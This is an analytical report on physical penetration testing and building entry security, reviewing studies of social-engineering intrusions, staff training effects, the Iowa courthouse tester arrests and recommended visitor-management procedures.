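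Real attempts aren't independent. A team that fails in the morning knows more about the building by the afternoon, but a receptionist who has just refused one odd visitor may be warier of the next. Buildings also differ. Suppose half of a firm's clients stop every attempt and the other half stop 60 percent. The average success rate per attempt is still 20 percent, but ten attempts at each client would get the team into only about half the buildings, rather than the 89 percent expected if every attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success. Retries still help in practice. In 2000, GAO's agents got into 18 of 21 sites on the first visit and the other three on the second.

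An owner worried about a patient thief may care more about the success rate per engagement than the rate per attempt, because an intruder who can come back tomorrow benefits from retries just as testers do. The per-engagement rate is misleading only as an estimate of how likely a stranger is to get past the desk on one visit.

### Clients, publication and sales

A testing firm's clients aren't a representative sample of buildings, because companies decide for themselves whether to hire testers. It is hard to tell how this biases the results. A company may commission a test because it suspects its doors are weak, or because it takes security unusually seriously and wants to check its work.

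Selective publication more clearly inflates the apparent success rate. Rapid7 introduces its series as "some of our favorite tales from the pen test desk". A test in which the receptionist phoned the right department and sent the tester home is less likely to be a favorite and would do less to attract new clients.

The firms also profit from the remedies they recommend. After giving its 90 percent figure, KyberAccess recommends its own software, among other measures, and offers a free trial. Raxis tells readers to use "an outside assessment firm such as Raxis", and Rapid7 ends its story by praising security training and tests like the one it describes. This doesn't make their claims false, and testers have seen more front desks fail than most people have. But these companies have little commercial reason to look for failed attempts that would lower the figure.

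### Stealing laptops at Dutch universities

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the targets themselves and counting every attempt, as Trajce Dimkov did for his doctorate at the University of Twente. According to *Stealing for science*, a university press release, he lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff members under the pretext of a user survey. He asked them to chain the laptop to the desk, protect it with a password, and lock the door whenever they left the room. He then asked students to steal the laptops for course credit. They succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts.

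This is a success rate of 50 percent per attempt (95 percent confidence interval 38 to 62 percent). If no laptop was stolen twice, the students eventually took all 30, which would be a success rate of 100 percent per laptop. In his thesis, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies*, Dimkov (2012) instead counts "more than 30 penetration tests" over three years at two universities. The two counts are compatible if a single test could include several attempts. Even in academic research, the success rate depends heavily on the unit counted.

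Some students got in because an employee had forgotten to lock the door. Others persuaded a cleaner or caretaker to open it, or posed as technicians. Some said they had left their laptop in their supervisor's office and needed it urgently to finish an assignment. A caretaker has a key but may not know whose laptop is on the desk, so only the supervisor could have exposed this story.

The press release doesn't break down the 30 failed attempts by cause, but *Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010) examined what stops thieves more generally, using penetration tests and records of real laptop thefts at two universities. It concluded that employees' security awareness did the most to stop theft, while surveillance cameras and access control played a limited role.

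That conclusion may not apply to ordinary offices. Dimkov and his co-authors point out that hundreds of outsiders walk around a university every day, so access control has less chance to work there than in the example building. Theft records also include only the thefts that happened, so they can't show how many thieves a camera or locked entrance deterred.

The 50 percent figure also has limits. The university's security staff knew about the tests in advance, which may have affected how they treated the students. Employees had also just been told explicitly to protect the laptop, which probably made them more careful than usual, though some may have cared less about a borrowed machine than about their own. The students were trying to get a laptop from an office, so their results aren't directly comparable with a professional team's rate for entering a building. They do show that amateurs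 can succeed often, using simple stories.

### The "visual hacking" trials

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied what a stranger could learn, once inside, from "visual hacking", its term for reading confidential information off desks, printers and screens. In its *Visual Hacking Experimental Study* (2015), a researcher posed as a temporary worker or consultant in 43 offices at eight US companies. A manager who knew about the study helped to arrange the cover and usually introduced the researcher to nearby staff. The researcher wore a temporary badge and had a desk.

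In each office, the researcher spent about two hours on average doing three tasks in full view of staff. The researcher walked around looking for information, put a stack of documents marked "confidential" into a briefcase, and used a phone to photograph what appeared to be confidential information on a screen.

The researcher obtained at least one type of information in 38 of the 43 trials, or 88 percent. The companies let the researcher in, so this figure doesn't measure how often testers gain entry. Success was also easy to achieve, because contact lists and staff directories counted and were the most common find. Ponemon Institute classed only 34 of the 168 items as sensitive, although about 16 of those were login details, which could be very useful to an intruder.

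The 43 trials make the result look more certain than it is. Every trial succeeded at six of the eight companies, but all three failed at a defense company, and two of three failed at an education and research organization. The outcome depended so heavily on the company that the evidence is closer to eight observations than to 43. Those eight companies had also volunteered, out of more than 100 that Ponemon Institute invited.

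Office workers confronted the researcher in 13 of the 43 trials (30 percent), and only one worker reported the behavior to a manager. The 30 percent is close to the 24 percent in the airport tests, but in the office trials a manager had usually vouched for the researcher. Staff therefore had reason to question the researcher's behavior but little reason to doubt that the researcher belonged there. The finding is most relevant to an intruder whom staff have already accepted as a new hire or temporary worker.

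A larger study, 3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* (2016), gives a slightly higher success rate of 91 percent for 157 trials at 46 companies in eight countries. Nobody stopped the tester in 68 percent of trials. The total includes the earlier US trials, so the study isn't fully independent confirmation. Excluding those trials leaves a success rate of about 92 percent in the other seven countries.

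3M sponsored both studies and sells privacy filters, which make a screen harder to read from the side. Its 2016 infographic, *Global Visual Hacking Experiment*, uses the 91 percent figure to advertise them. Yet the US data give the filters little support. Filters were in use in 50 percent of the 20 trials in which the researcher obtained three or fewer types of information, and in 43 percent of the 23 trials in which the researcher obtained more. This was the smallest difference among the five precautions Ponemon Institute compared, and with so few trials it could easily be due to chance.

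### How tests differ from crimes

A tester who gets caught can show a letter of authorization, while an intruder may go to prison. Testers can therefore be bolder and calmer, which probably helps them look as if they belong. But they also have limited time and must follow rules that an intruder can ignore. Tests may thus overstate a nervous thief's chances of getting in and understate those of a patient, well-funded one.

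A case in Iowa illustrates these differences and the legal risks that remain. In 2019 the state's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its judicial buildings. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed testers to impersonate staff and contractors, give false reasons for entering, and tailgate employees, but not to subvert alarms, force doors open, or enter areas that required protective equipment.

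Early on September 11, Coalfire's testers Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn found a door unlocked at the Dallas County courthouse. They closed it, let it lock, and reopened it with a tool. When an alarm went off, they waited for the police and showed them a letter naming state employees who could confirm the job. Deputies contacted some of those employees and seemed satisfied.

Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and had the two men arrested. He thought opening the door with a tool violated the ban on forcing doors. He also said they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One contact listed in the letter hadn't answered the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The two men spent nearly 24 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary and possessing burglary tools, reduced the charges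 to trespass, and dropped the case on January 30, 2020.

The dispute was partly about who could authorize the test. The state had hired Coalfire, but the county owned the courthouse. Leonard insisted that he controlled the building and that only he could approve such work, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't understood how ownership was split between state and county. Judicial officials also said they hadn't expected tests outside business hours, but the testers maintain that the client specifically asked for them.

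The testers sued the county and Leonard. Diaz (2026), the testers' lawyer, confirms in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the defendants agreed on January 21, 2026 to pay $600,000 to settle the lawsuit. Breached.company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals*, a commentary sympathetic to the testers, dates the settlement to January 23 and reports that the county did not admit liability. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) argue in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that the settlement confirms their work was authorized, but a settlement without an admission of liability doesn't decide that question.

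The case also shows that testers and burglars can do the same thing with different outcomes. De Mercurio and Wynn say they gained access to all five sites where the client had approved physical tests. Police caught up with them at two of the five. At one, the Judicial Branch Building, a state trooper found them, verified their authorization and let them continue. A burglar would probably have gone to jail, but the testers count the site as a success. At the other, the courthouse, a burglar might have fled when the alarm went off, and so had only a few minutes inside.

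The letter of authorization has the same weakness as a false technician's paperwork, because the person being checked supplies the phone numbers on it. To verify the job independently, the officers would have had to look up the court administration's number themselves.

Telling the police in advance would avoid this problem but make a test less realistic. The client had asked Coalfire not to tell local police, and Diaz said the secrecy was meant to protect the value of the test. After the arrests, McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist on informing law enforcement before testing public buildings. Officers who know about a test may respond differently to an alarm, so the results would be less useful for judging the police response, though they could still show how staff behave.

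Chris Nickerson, founder of the security company LARES Consulting, blamed the arrests partly on poor planning and contract management by the company that sent the testers, not only on the sheriff. He said the industry had no good standard to remind newcomers to ask whether the city, the state and the building's owner had all agreed to the test. Coalfire has since introduced walk-throughs and joint site visits with clients to protect its testers, according to its *Dark Reading Confidential interviews CEO Tom McAndrew* (2024).

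### Limiting harm to employees

Covert tests also involve lying to employees who haven't agreed to take part. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010), in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering*, warn that badly run deception can upset employees, violate their privacy, damage their trust in the organization, and lead to lawsuits and lost productivity. They propose two methods for tests where the tester tries to obtain an object through social engineering. They tried both methods, which aim to reduce the impact on employees, in tests over two years.

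The laptop study had some practical safeguards of this kind. Dimkov lent out the laptops himself, so employees didn't lose their own computers, and he told security staff in advance so that the students wouldn't end up in jail. But the employees who accepted the laptops were deceived into thinking they were taking part in a user survey.

Employees also need an explanation afterward. At the end of the US visual hacking trials, usually on the same day, a manager introduced the researcher to nearby staff and asked what they had noticed. Rapid7's tester told the employee who had stopped him that it was good to ask questions, and let the employee leave believing his false answer. Unless someone corrected this later, the employee would have thought his challenge had worked.

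Testers can also rule out some deceptions. Archibald and Renaud (2019), in *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, compiled ethical principles from earlier research and used them to exclude techniques they considered unethical. An intruder doesn't have to respect these limits, and could threaten a receptionist or invent a medical emergency. Ethical tests will therefore tend to understate what a ruthless intruder could do, but a company can't remove that bias without using the same tactics on its employees.

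## Do training and repeated testing make staff challenge strangers?

Training makes staff more likely to refuse a stranger's request, at least for a short time. There is much less evidence that it makes them challenge a stranger who asks for nothing. In the best experiment, a short awareness campaign cut the share of employees who gave a stranger their office key from 62.5 to 37.0 percent. A later telephone experiment suggests that this kind of effect can disappear within two weeks. Unauthorized entry fell at American airports and Texas schools during repeated testing, but this may be due more to better-secured doors than to employees becoming more willing to challenge strangers.

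### The office-key experiment

Researchers at the University of Twente published an experiment on their own colleagues in 2015. Thirty-one people playing "offenders" visited 118 employees in their offices and followed a script that ended with a request for the employee's key. Before the visits, the researchers gave some of the employees, chosen at random, a leaflet about this kind of deception and a small reminder to keep. Half of the offenders also invoked authority when asking for the key, which made no significant difference.

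Of the 72 employees who hadn't received the material, 45 (62.5 percent) handed over their key, compared with 17 of the 46 who had (37.0 percent). The difference is 25.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 43 points, so the campaign probably helped, but its benefit could have been small or very large.

The group sizes are slightly puzzling because the researchers set out to give the material to half of the employees. In their telephone experiment, they counted anyone who couldn't remember the material as untrained. If they did the same here, the trained group contained only people who had paid attention, and the result overstates how much a leaflet would help a whole workforce.

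University of Twente's *PhD Defence Jan-Willem Bullee* (2017), a summary of the lead researcher's thesis, says 58.62 percent of untrained employees gave up their keys, instead of 62.5 percent. The thesis keeps the same 46 trained employees but apparently compares them with the 116 people from the smart-lock experiment by Bullée and colleagues, rather than with the original 72. If those 116 include the original 72, then 23 of the other 44, or 52 percent, gave up their keys, which lowered the average. With this larger comparison group, the benefit of training shrinks to about 22 percentage points. The comparison among the original 118 is the better test of training because the researchers described assigning those people at random.

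Refusing to hand over a key is also easier than challenging a stranger who asks for nothing. Some employees in the smart-lock experiment refused because they could reactivate the key themselves, so they stopped the visitor without doubting his story.

The untrained employees' mistakes could have been harmful. Bullée recalled in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) that employees often gave the offenders a whole set of keys, including their own home and car keys.

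### How long the benefit lasts

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested how quickly the effect of a similar campaign wears off. Departmental secretaries, who didn't know they were helping with an experiment, emailed staff a leaflet about scams and handed out card holders printed with a reminder to verify requests and report incidents. Some departments received the material two weeks before the test, others one week before, and the rest not at all. Four students then phoned 48 researchers and lecturers, claimed that their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program.

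| Group | People who ran the program | Success rate per person called | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 12 of 26 | 46% | 29 to 65% |
| Campaign one week earlier | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2 to 38% |
| Campaign two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28 to 79% |

The campaign appeared to work very well for a week and then stop working entirely, but each trained group had only 11 people. The researchers calculated a 3 percent probability of a difference this large arising by chance when comparing no campaign with one week, and 2 percent when comparing one week with two. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 6 percent for both comparisons.

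The design adds further doubt because the researchers assigned whole departments rather than individuals. The 48 people came from only nine research groups, so one unusually cautious department could have produced much of the result. The researchers also moved people who had forgotten the material into the untrained group, which made the comparison less random.

The loss would be surprisingly fast compared with other kinds of training. Bullée and colleagues cite studies in which nurses' knowledge of resuscitation declined over ten weeks and pilots' flying skills declined between six and twelve months after training. In a phishing study, people's ability to recognize fraudulent emails had not clearly declined after seven days. Everyone counted in the two-week group of the telephone study remembered receiving and reading the material, so forgetting the campaign altogether can't explain the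 result. They may have forgotten the details, or failed to connect a leaflet about scams with a helpful caller.

The thesis reports a larger version of the telephone experiment, with 92 people. In it, 17.2 percent of trained employees ran the program, compared with 40 percent of the others. The thesis still concludes that campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term.

Other research suggests that training can have longer-lasting effects. In a master's thesis, *Promoting information secure behaviour in an organizational context*, De Bruin (2016) found that measures to make staff at a Dutch ministry lock their screens still had an effect up to two months after they ended. But locking a screen is easier to turn into a habit than challenging a stranger, because employees do it several times a day and don't have to confront anyone. Most employees will rarely, if ever, meet an intruder.

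A wider review, the Twente student meta-analysis *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, is also inconclusive about whether the benefit of training fades. It combined experiments that tried to make people less vulnerable to deception and found an average benefit of 0.503 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average trained person resists better than about 69 percent of untrained people. The office-key result is about 0.58 standard deviations by a standard conversion, so it is fairly typical.

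The benefit was smaller in studies that waited longer before testing people, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The benefit may still fade with time, because differences in the studies' methods and subjects could have hidden a real decline. The most effective interventions taught people to recognize fraudulent web addresses. Visitors have no equivalent feature for a receptionist to inspect, so the average may overstate the benefit of training at a front desk.

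If the benefit fades, the obvious remedy is to repeat the training. Bullée considers repetition vital, but warns in the article for CREST that repeating the same message is ineffective and may backfire. He recommends regular training with fresh methods and materials, starting when an employee joins. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, but each tested a single campaign, so they can't show how often to repeat the training.

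### An intruder who can ask several people

The trained employees' 37 percent is still a high rate if an intruder can try again with someone else. If each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of three agrees is about 95 percent for untrained employees (1 − 0.375³) and 75 percent for trained ones (1 − 0.63³). Training therefore cuts an intruder's chance of success by about two-fifths with one person but by only about one-fifth with three. To keep that chance below 10 percent over three attempts, training would have to bring each person's rate down to about 3.5 percent.

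The calculation changes if people who refuse also report the stranger. Let r be the probability that a refusal leads to a report that stops the intruder before the next attempt. The probability that an attempt is refused but the intruder can try again is s = (1 − p)(1 − r), so the chance of success within three attempts is p(1 + s + s²).

| Chance that a refusal leads to a report that stops the intruder | Intruder's chance with untrained staff | Intruder's chance with trained staff |
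|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 75% |
| 25% | 85% | 63% |
| 50% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 63% | 37% |

Untrained employees whose refusals stop the intruder half the time do about as well as trained employees who report nothing. Reporting matters even more against a persistent intruder. If nobody reports anything, an intruder who asks ten trained employees has a 99 percent chance of success. If half of all refusals stop the intruder, the chance never rises above 54 percent, no matter how many trained employees the intruder asks.

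Companies can't assume that reports will be so common. In the US visual hacking trials, office workers confronted the researcher in 13 trials, but only one worker told a manager. If one refusal in 13 led to an effective report, the intruder would still get past trained employees within three attempts about 71 percent of the time. The workers in the trials had some reason to trust the researcher, so they may have been more willing to report a complete stranger.

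These figures are only illustrations, because colleagues may share the same habits or warn each other informally. The 37 percent also comes from only 46 people, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 25 to 51 percent. Across that range, the chance of success within three attempts, without reports, is 57 to 89 percent.

A company can make reporting strangers easier than challenging them. An employee who dreads asking a stranger for a badge can still end the conversation politely and then phone the front desk. The call only helps if somebody answers and goes to look for the stranger.

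### Repeated tests at airports

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers the best-known example of repeated testing backed by enforcement. It began its tests after the Inspector General's investigators got into secure areas on 68 percent of attempts in 1998 and 1999. Stefani gave Congress these results in 2000:

| Testers and period | Airports | What counted as success | Success rate per attempt |
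|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General, December 1998 to April 1999 | 8 | Entering a secure area | 68% |
| FAA, spring 1999 | 79 | Entering a secure area | 56% |
| FAA, December 1999 and January 2000 | 10 | Entering without a challenge from employees | 40% |
| FAA, February 2000, results up to February 23 | 80 | Entering without a challenge from employees | 32% |
| FAA, February and March 2000 | 83 | Entering without a challenge from employees | 31% |

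The last two rows describe the same round of tests at different dates, so they don't confirm each other.

The rate more than halved in about a year, and Stefani concluded that widespread testing can improve compliance. That may well be right, but the figures can't establish it. The later rounds excluded entries in which an employee challenged the tester, while Stefani describes the earlier rates simply as entries. A tester who got through a door and was then questioned might count as a success in 1999 and a failure in 2000, which could explain part of the fall.

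The airports also changed between rounds, and the 10 in the third may have been easier or harder to enter than the 79 in the second. The most useful comparison is the fall from 56 percent in the second round to 31 percent in the last, because those rounds covered similar numbers of airports, 79 and 83. That comparison still doesn't separate a change in behavior from the change in what testers counted.

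The routes the testers chose could matter as much. In the Inspector General's tests, testers succeeded on 95 percent of attempts when they followed employees and 16 percent at vehicle gates. If a new round had included three attempts at vehicle gates for every one at following an employee, about 36 percent would have succeeded, even if no employee had changed their behavior. Without a breakdown of the FAA's attempts by route, we can't correct for this.

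The FAA had already drawn a mistaken conclusion by comparing different measures. It called its spring 1999 results "strikingly" different from the Inspector General's because in 96 percent of its tests nobody had boarded an aircraft and stayed there unchallenged for three minutes. Stefani objected that some tests, such as driving through a vehicle gate, could never have led to a boarding. On the more comparable measure of getting into a secure area, the FAA's rate was only 12 points lower than the Inspector General's. Stefani also told Congress that the FAA had used a different procedure for boarding aircraft in each round, so the decline in boardings might not show an improvement either.

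Even a real improvement wouldn't necessarily mean employees had become more willing to challenge people. At one airport, employees were still letting testers in during the later rounds. After the FAA demanded a correction, the airport posted guards at the doors, and access was then "effectively controlled" without any change in the employees' habits.

Stefani didn't expect testing to be enough on its own. The FAA was planning rules that would let it penalize individual employees for breaking access rules, rather than only their airline or airport. It planned to make airports reward compliance as well as punish violations. The tests up to March 2000 took place before those rules, so they provide no evidence of whether personal penalties work.

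### School audits in Texas

Texas has a larger and more recent program. After a directive from the governor in June 2022, inspectors began trying to enter schools without authorization. When they found a failing, the school had to correct it, and its district had to train staff and present the findings to the school board. In the first school year, inspectors got into 312 of 7,200 campuses, or 4.3 percent, according to the Texas School Safety Center's *Statewide Intruder Detection Audits* (2023). By 2024–25 the rate was 2.46 percent, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Safety and Security in Texas*.

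Staff didn't become much more likely to stop an inspector who had got in. In the first year, 53.5 percent of the inspectors who entered (167 of 312) met no challenge. In 2024–25, 51.23 percent (104 of 203, counts inferred from the report's percentages) reached the front office without anyone stopping or approaching them. The share who were challenged therefore rose by about 2 percentage points, but the uncertainty runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 11.

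The training may explain the difference. The state requires schools with failings to repair faulty exterior doors and train staff to secure them, which doesn't directly teach anyone to approach a stranger. In both years, more than 85 percent of successful entries were through a secondary door. Front offices also improved at a routine task, with the share that checked a visitor's identity against a database rising from 68 to 85 percent.

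The lack of progress on challenges may have a more favorable explanation. These figures include only schools where an inspector got in. If the schools with the most alert staff fixed their doors first, those left in the figures would have less vigilant staff, which could hide an improvement elsewhere. The audits can't show how staff at the other schools would have treated a stranger, because no inspector got in.

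The fall in successful entries is also hard to attribute to testing. According to Texas Education Agency's *Intruder Detection Audits 2023-2024*, the state refined the audit process for the second year and raised its goal from at least 75 percent of campuses to all eligible ones. The law behind the later audits requires inspectors to notify a district's superintendent at least seven days before a scheduled audit, according to the agency's *Intruder Detection Audit Annual Report*. Schools aren't supposed to know about the audits in advance, but a superintendent could easily prompt staff to check the doors that week.

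Texas schools had a far lower entry rate than airports or veterans' hospitals, but inspectors who got inside still went unchallenged about half the time. School staff did better than airline staff, who challenged investigators within three minutes in 24 percent of boardings. An unfamiliar adult stands out more in a school corridor than at an airport, so training may explain little of the difference.

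### Fatigue and resentment

One argument against relying on challenges is that nearly all of them will be false alarms. If each of the 500 employees in the example building challenged one unfamiliar person a month, they would make 6,000 challenges a year. Even if one intruder came every year, an employee could expect to question only colleagues and legitimate visitors for an entire career. People tend to stop responding to an alarm that is almost always wrong, which is known as alarm fatigue.

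Airport baggage screening seems to have had a similar problem. Stefani described FAA tests in which operators cleared a test bag without searching it, even though the machine had sounded an alarm. The FAA blamed the operators' performance rather than the machine, but this doesn't prove fatigue was the cause. Many operators had little practice, since more than half of the explosives-detection machines screened fewer bags in a day than they could handle in an hour.

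The FAA gave screeners more threats to find by using software that projected images of fake weapons or whole fake bags onto their screens, to keep them alert and measure how many they spotted. Covert tests can do something similar at a reception desk. If a desk receives 25,000 visitors a year, perhaps one of them suspicious, adding one test visitor a month would raise the rate to about one in 2,000. That is still rare, and each test needs a person to carry it out, whereas software can show a screener a fake bag several times a shift.

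Efforts to change staff behavior may also cause resentment. *Nudging is Ineffective When Attitudes Are Unsupportive* (2021) describes an experiment at a Dutch local government department where few employees followed a rule to wear their badge on a lanyard. The researchers tried two "nudges", small prompts meant to encourage compliance without forcing it, and didn't find enough evidence that either worked. More employees viewed the nudges and the rule favorably than unfavorably, but many disliked or didn't understand them, and some found the nudges paternalistic.

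Wearing a badge is much easier for employees than confronting a stranger, so they could resist challenging strangers more than they resist wearing badges. Challenges are also less useful when many employees don't wear badges. If half the staff in a building don't display one, a missing badge is almost no evidence that someone doesn't belong there.

Explaining the rule may reduce resentment, particularly if managers let employees challenge them too, but the lanyard experiment didn't test this. A company can at least check whether staff understand and accept the rule before testing whether they follow it.

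### Who gets challenged

Employees have to decide which strangers look out of place, and prejudice can affect that decision. Google encouraged its employees to check each other's badges and asked its security staff to do the same. Some employees told management that Black and Latinx workers had their badges checked more often than others, according to The Star's *Google campus security singled out Black, Latinx employees* (2020). Business Today reports that Google and other technology companies had long told employees to ask for identification from people who followed them through secure doors.

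Google announced on June 17, 2020 that it was ending its "tailgater" ID checks, according to The Star's *Google sets 2025 leadership diversity goal, ends ‘tailgater’ ID checks* (2020). Google's *Our commitments to racial equity* acknowledged that the process was "susceptible to bias". The company said it had spent the previous year researching the problem, listening to Black employees and testing new procedures, and would now rely on its existing "robust security infrastructure".

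The complaints and Google's response are good evidence that the problem was real, but they don't show how large it was. Measuring that would require counts of the people employees stopped and of the people who walked through the doors, so that the two groups could be compared. Experiments help little here. The telephone experiment found no clear difference in success between male and female callers, but only four people made the calls, and all were Dutch.

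Biased challenges also make a building less secure. Suppose employees challenge 30 percent of strangers from a minority group but 10 percent of strangers who resemble most of the staff. Intruders can send someone who resembles most of the staff and has a 90 percent chance of getting past any one employee. An average challenge rate would not show this weakness.

A company can remove the employee's discretion by requiring everyone, including friends and senior managers, to present a card at the badge door, so that asking a follower for one doesn't single anyone out. The rule can still fail if employees enforce it only on people they already find suspicious. A company could check for this by sending testers of different backgrounds with the same story and comparing how often staff challenge each one, though it would need many attempts to detect a modest difference.

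While preparing to bring employees back to the office, Google stopped asking them to check each other. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this let more intruders in, and even Google might struggle to separate the policy's effect from the pandemic's.

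## Which entry procedures work without relying on staff to confront people?

The procedures that depend least on confrontation let a visitor in only when a record or a person inside the building confirms the visit. If the appointment book has no entry for a visitor, the receptionist doesn't have to judge whether they look honest or accuse them of lying. The visitor waits in the lobby until an employee vouches for them. Official guidance in the United States and Britain recommends most of these procedures, but there is little evidence of how many intruders they stop.

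### A contractor's visit

Suppose a cooling unit in the example building's restricted room breaks down, and the facilities manager orders an outside technician. The day before the visit, the manager enters the technician's name, company, job and arrival time in the visitor system. The Department of Homeland Security's *Visitor Management for DHS Headquarters and DHS Component Headquarters Facilities* (2014) also has the host file the request, ideally at least 24 hours ahead, which leaves time for a criminal history check. ProtectUK recommends 24 hours' notice too, but expects visitors and contractors to give it themselves. An intruder can also give notice, so this is weaker unless somebody inside confirms the visit. If only employees can register visits, a false technician has to deceive an employee beforehand, or learn about a real visit and turn up in the real technician's place.

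An employee who registers a visitor may have been fooled by a fake message, so the facilities manager calls the repair company on the number in the building's own contract records and confirms the job and the technician's name. NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, tells organizations to keep a list of authorized maintenance companies or personnel, which the manager can also check. NPSA adds that a contractor's employer must agree to report changes in the contractor's vetting or employment status. Otherwise, a technician whom the repair company dismissed last week could still pass every check at the desk. An intruder would need a job at the repair company, or help from someone inside it, to get past this step.

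When the technician arrives, the receptionist checks that the name on their identity document matches the one the repair company gave. NIST offers a stricter version that requires two forms of identification. Where the risk justifies it, the Interagency Security Committee suggests training staff to spot fakes and giving them magnifiers and black lights. ProtectUK recommends verifying a contractor's identity on each visit, even if the contractor already has a photo pass. To pass these checks, an intruder needs a convincing document in the name of the technician expected that day.

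A badge inspection achieves much less when guards have no record to compare the badge with. *How Real-World Testing Exposed Physical Security Gaps* (Lucas, 2026) describes a test in which testers from the security firm Triskele Labs posed as contractors at a staffed checkpoint. The guards challenged them, briefly reviewed the identification they had prepared, let them in, and then left them alone in a secured server room with the door closed. Unlike most staff in the covert tests, these guards confronted the strangers, but it didn't help because the testers had supplied all the evidence. Triskele Labs sells such tests and chose which one to publish, so the case illustrates how a check can fail but doesn't indicate how often this happens.

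The technician then receives a pass for the day. NPSA recommends that passes for unescorted visitors expire at the end of the day, and ProtectUK says contractors' passes should show an expiry date. Electronic expiry is stronger because the card reader rejects an old pass, while a printed date only works if somebody checks it. Neither makes the first visit harder, but electronic expiry stops an intruder who keeps the pass from using it to open a door the next day. NPSA also recommends separating duties within the access system. In its example, guards handle alarms and supervisors issue temporary passes, so an intruder who wins over a guard still has to persuade a supervisor to get a working card.

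An escort meets the technician at the desk and stays throughout the repair. For high-risk visitors, the Interagency Security Committee wants the escort to stay within 10 feet and keep continuous visual and verbal control, with a briefing beforehand and a debriefing afterward. The escort also needs to understand the work, which an escort at the Barclays branch might not have. NIST requires anyone who supervises unauthorized maintenance staff to have both technical competence and permission to be there. A false technician would then have to do the damage in front of someone who understands the repair, or get away from that person. GAO's agents slipped away from an escort in 2000, so escorts should be told to call the guard immediately if they lose sight of a visitor.

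Escorting every visitor also spares employees an awkward judgment about whom to trust. ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for US defense contractors, advises against letting visitors walk around without an escort, "even those people you know well". Because the rule applies to everyone, following it doesn't imply that a particular visitor is suspicious.

After the repair, the escort brings the technician back to the desk, where the receptionist takes the pass and records the time. ProtectUK makes the sponsor responsible for the pass's return. NIST says a visitor record includes the purpose of the visit, the person visited, and the times of entry and departure. If no departure has been recorded when the office closes, the guard can call the escort and search the building. A visitor who had slipped away to wait for staff to leave would have to hide from that search. Sign-out does little against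 a thief who leaves on time, although NIST also offers a check at the exit for stolen information or equipment.

### Couriers and new hires

Couriers rarely need to go past the lobby, so the example building can put a delivery counter there, where the receptionist signs for parcels and employees collect them. A person posing as a courier would then have to follow someone in or invent a different reason to go further.

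Delivery entrances need the same controls as the front entrance. The Interagency Security Committee warns that people could bypass screening through open areas such as loading docks, and recommends locking or guarding these entrances. NIST suggests restricting access to delivery areas and isolating them from computer systems, and tells organizations to control and record equipment that enters or leaves. If a delivery is too heavy to leave at the counter, such as a rack of servers, the host can register the driver and arrange an escort, as for a contractor.

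A new hire has a manager who expects them. The personnel department sends the desk a list of people starting that day, and the receptionist calls the manager on the number in the company's directory. The new hire waits in the lobby until the manager comes down. An impostor would have to give a name on the list and convince a manager who has probably interviewed the real person, at least by video. NPSA recommends checking the new hire's identity again when the company issues their card, and doesn't allow anyone else to collect it.

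The procedure also has to cover the following days, when a new hire's card may not work and a helpful colleague may hold the door. The company should send the new hire back to the desk for a temporary pass, because an intruder with no card could exploit an exception for people whose cards don't work.

### Barriers that admit one person at a time

Barriers can stop people from following others in, so staff don't have to. NIST describes the access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, as a way to prevent tailgating and piggybacking. Its controls can limit how many people enter and hold them between the doors while the system or a guard verifies their authorization. Security Magazine, a trade publication, recommends portals for the most sensitive areas and optical turnstiles for lobbies. The turnstiles detect followers and alert staff, but if a turnstile only sounds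 an alarm, somebody still has to respond.

However, a barrier will admit a false contractor whom reception has registered and given a working pass, because they are one person with one valid card. Vestibules make tailgating harder, but they do not prevent pretexting if receptionists accept cover stories.

A wheelchair user or an employee with a trolley may need a wider gate than a turnstile, and NPSA notes that access systems must meet equality law and fire regulations. If a guard opens the wider gate by hand for anyone who asks, an intruder will prefer it to the turnstile.

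### Making it easier to question someone

A company can make questioning a stranger less daunting, though no procedure removes every need to do it. For example, if everyone must present their own card, asking a follower for one becomes routine.

Passes can also reveal a problem without staff having to judge the person. ProtectUK suggests that companies consider making visitor passes clearly different from staff badges, and check whether employees know what all the passes look like. If an "escort required" pass is bright red, an employee who sees its wearer alone in a corridor knows that something has gone wrong. The employee can phone the desk without first deciding whether the visitor is just lost.

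ProtectUK tells companies to let staff "challenge or report suspicions", so employees can report someone instead of confronting them. It also recommends assuring employees that the company will investigate reports, and giving examples of past reports that led to good outcomes. This could encourage reporting by people like the office workers in the US visual hacking trials, who rarely told a manager after confronting the researcher.

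Guards can use chance to decide whom to stop. For security screening, the Interagency Security Committee describes selecting people at a random interval, such as every fifth or fifteenth person, and changing the interval between sessions. A coin, dice or software can set the interval. The committee says random screening protects against discrimination. A company could use the same method for badge checks, so that being stopped has nothing to do with how someone looks. This would address the kind of bias that Google's employees reported, if guards kept to the interval.

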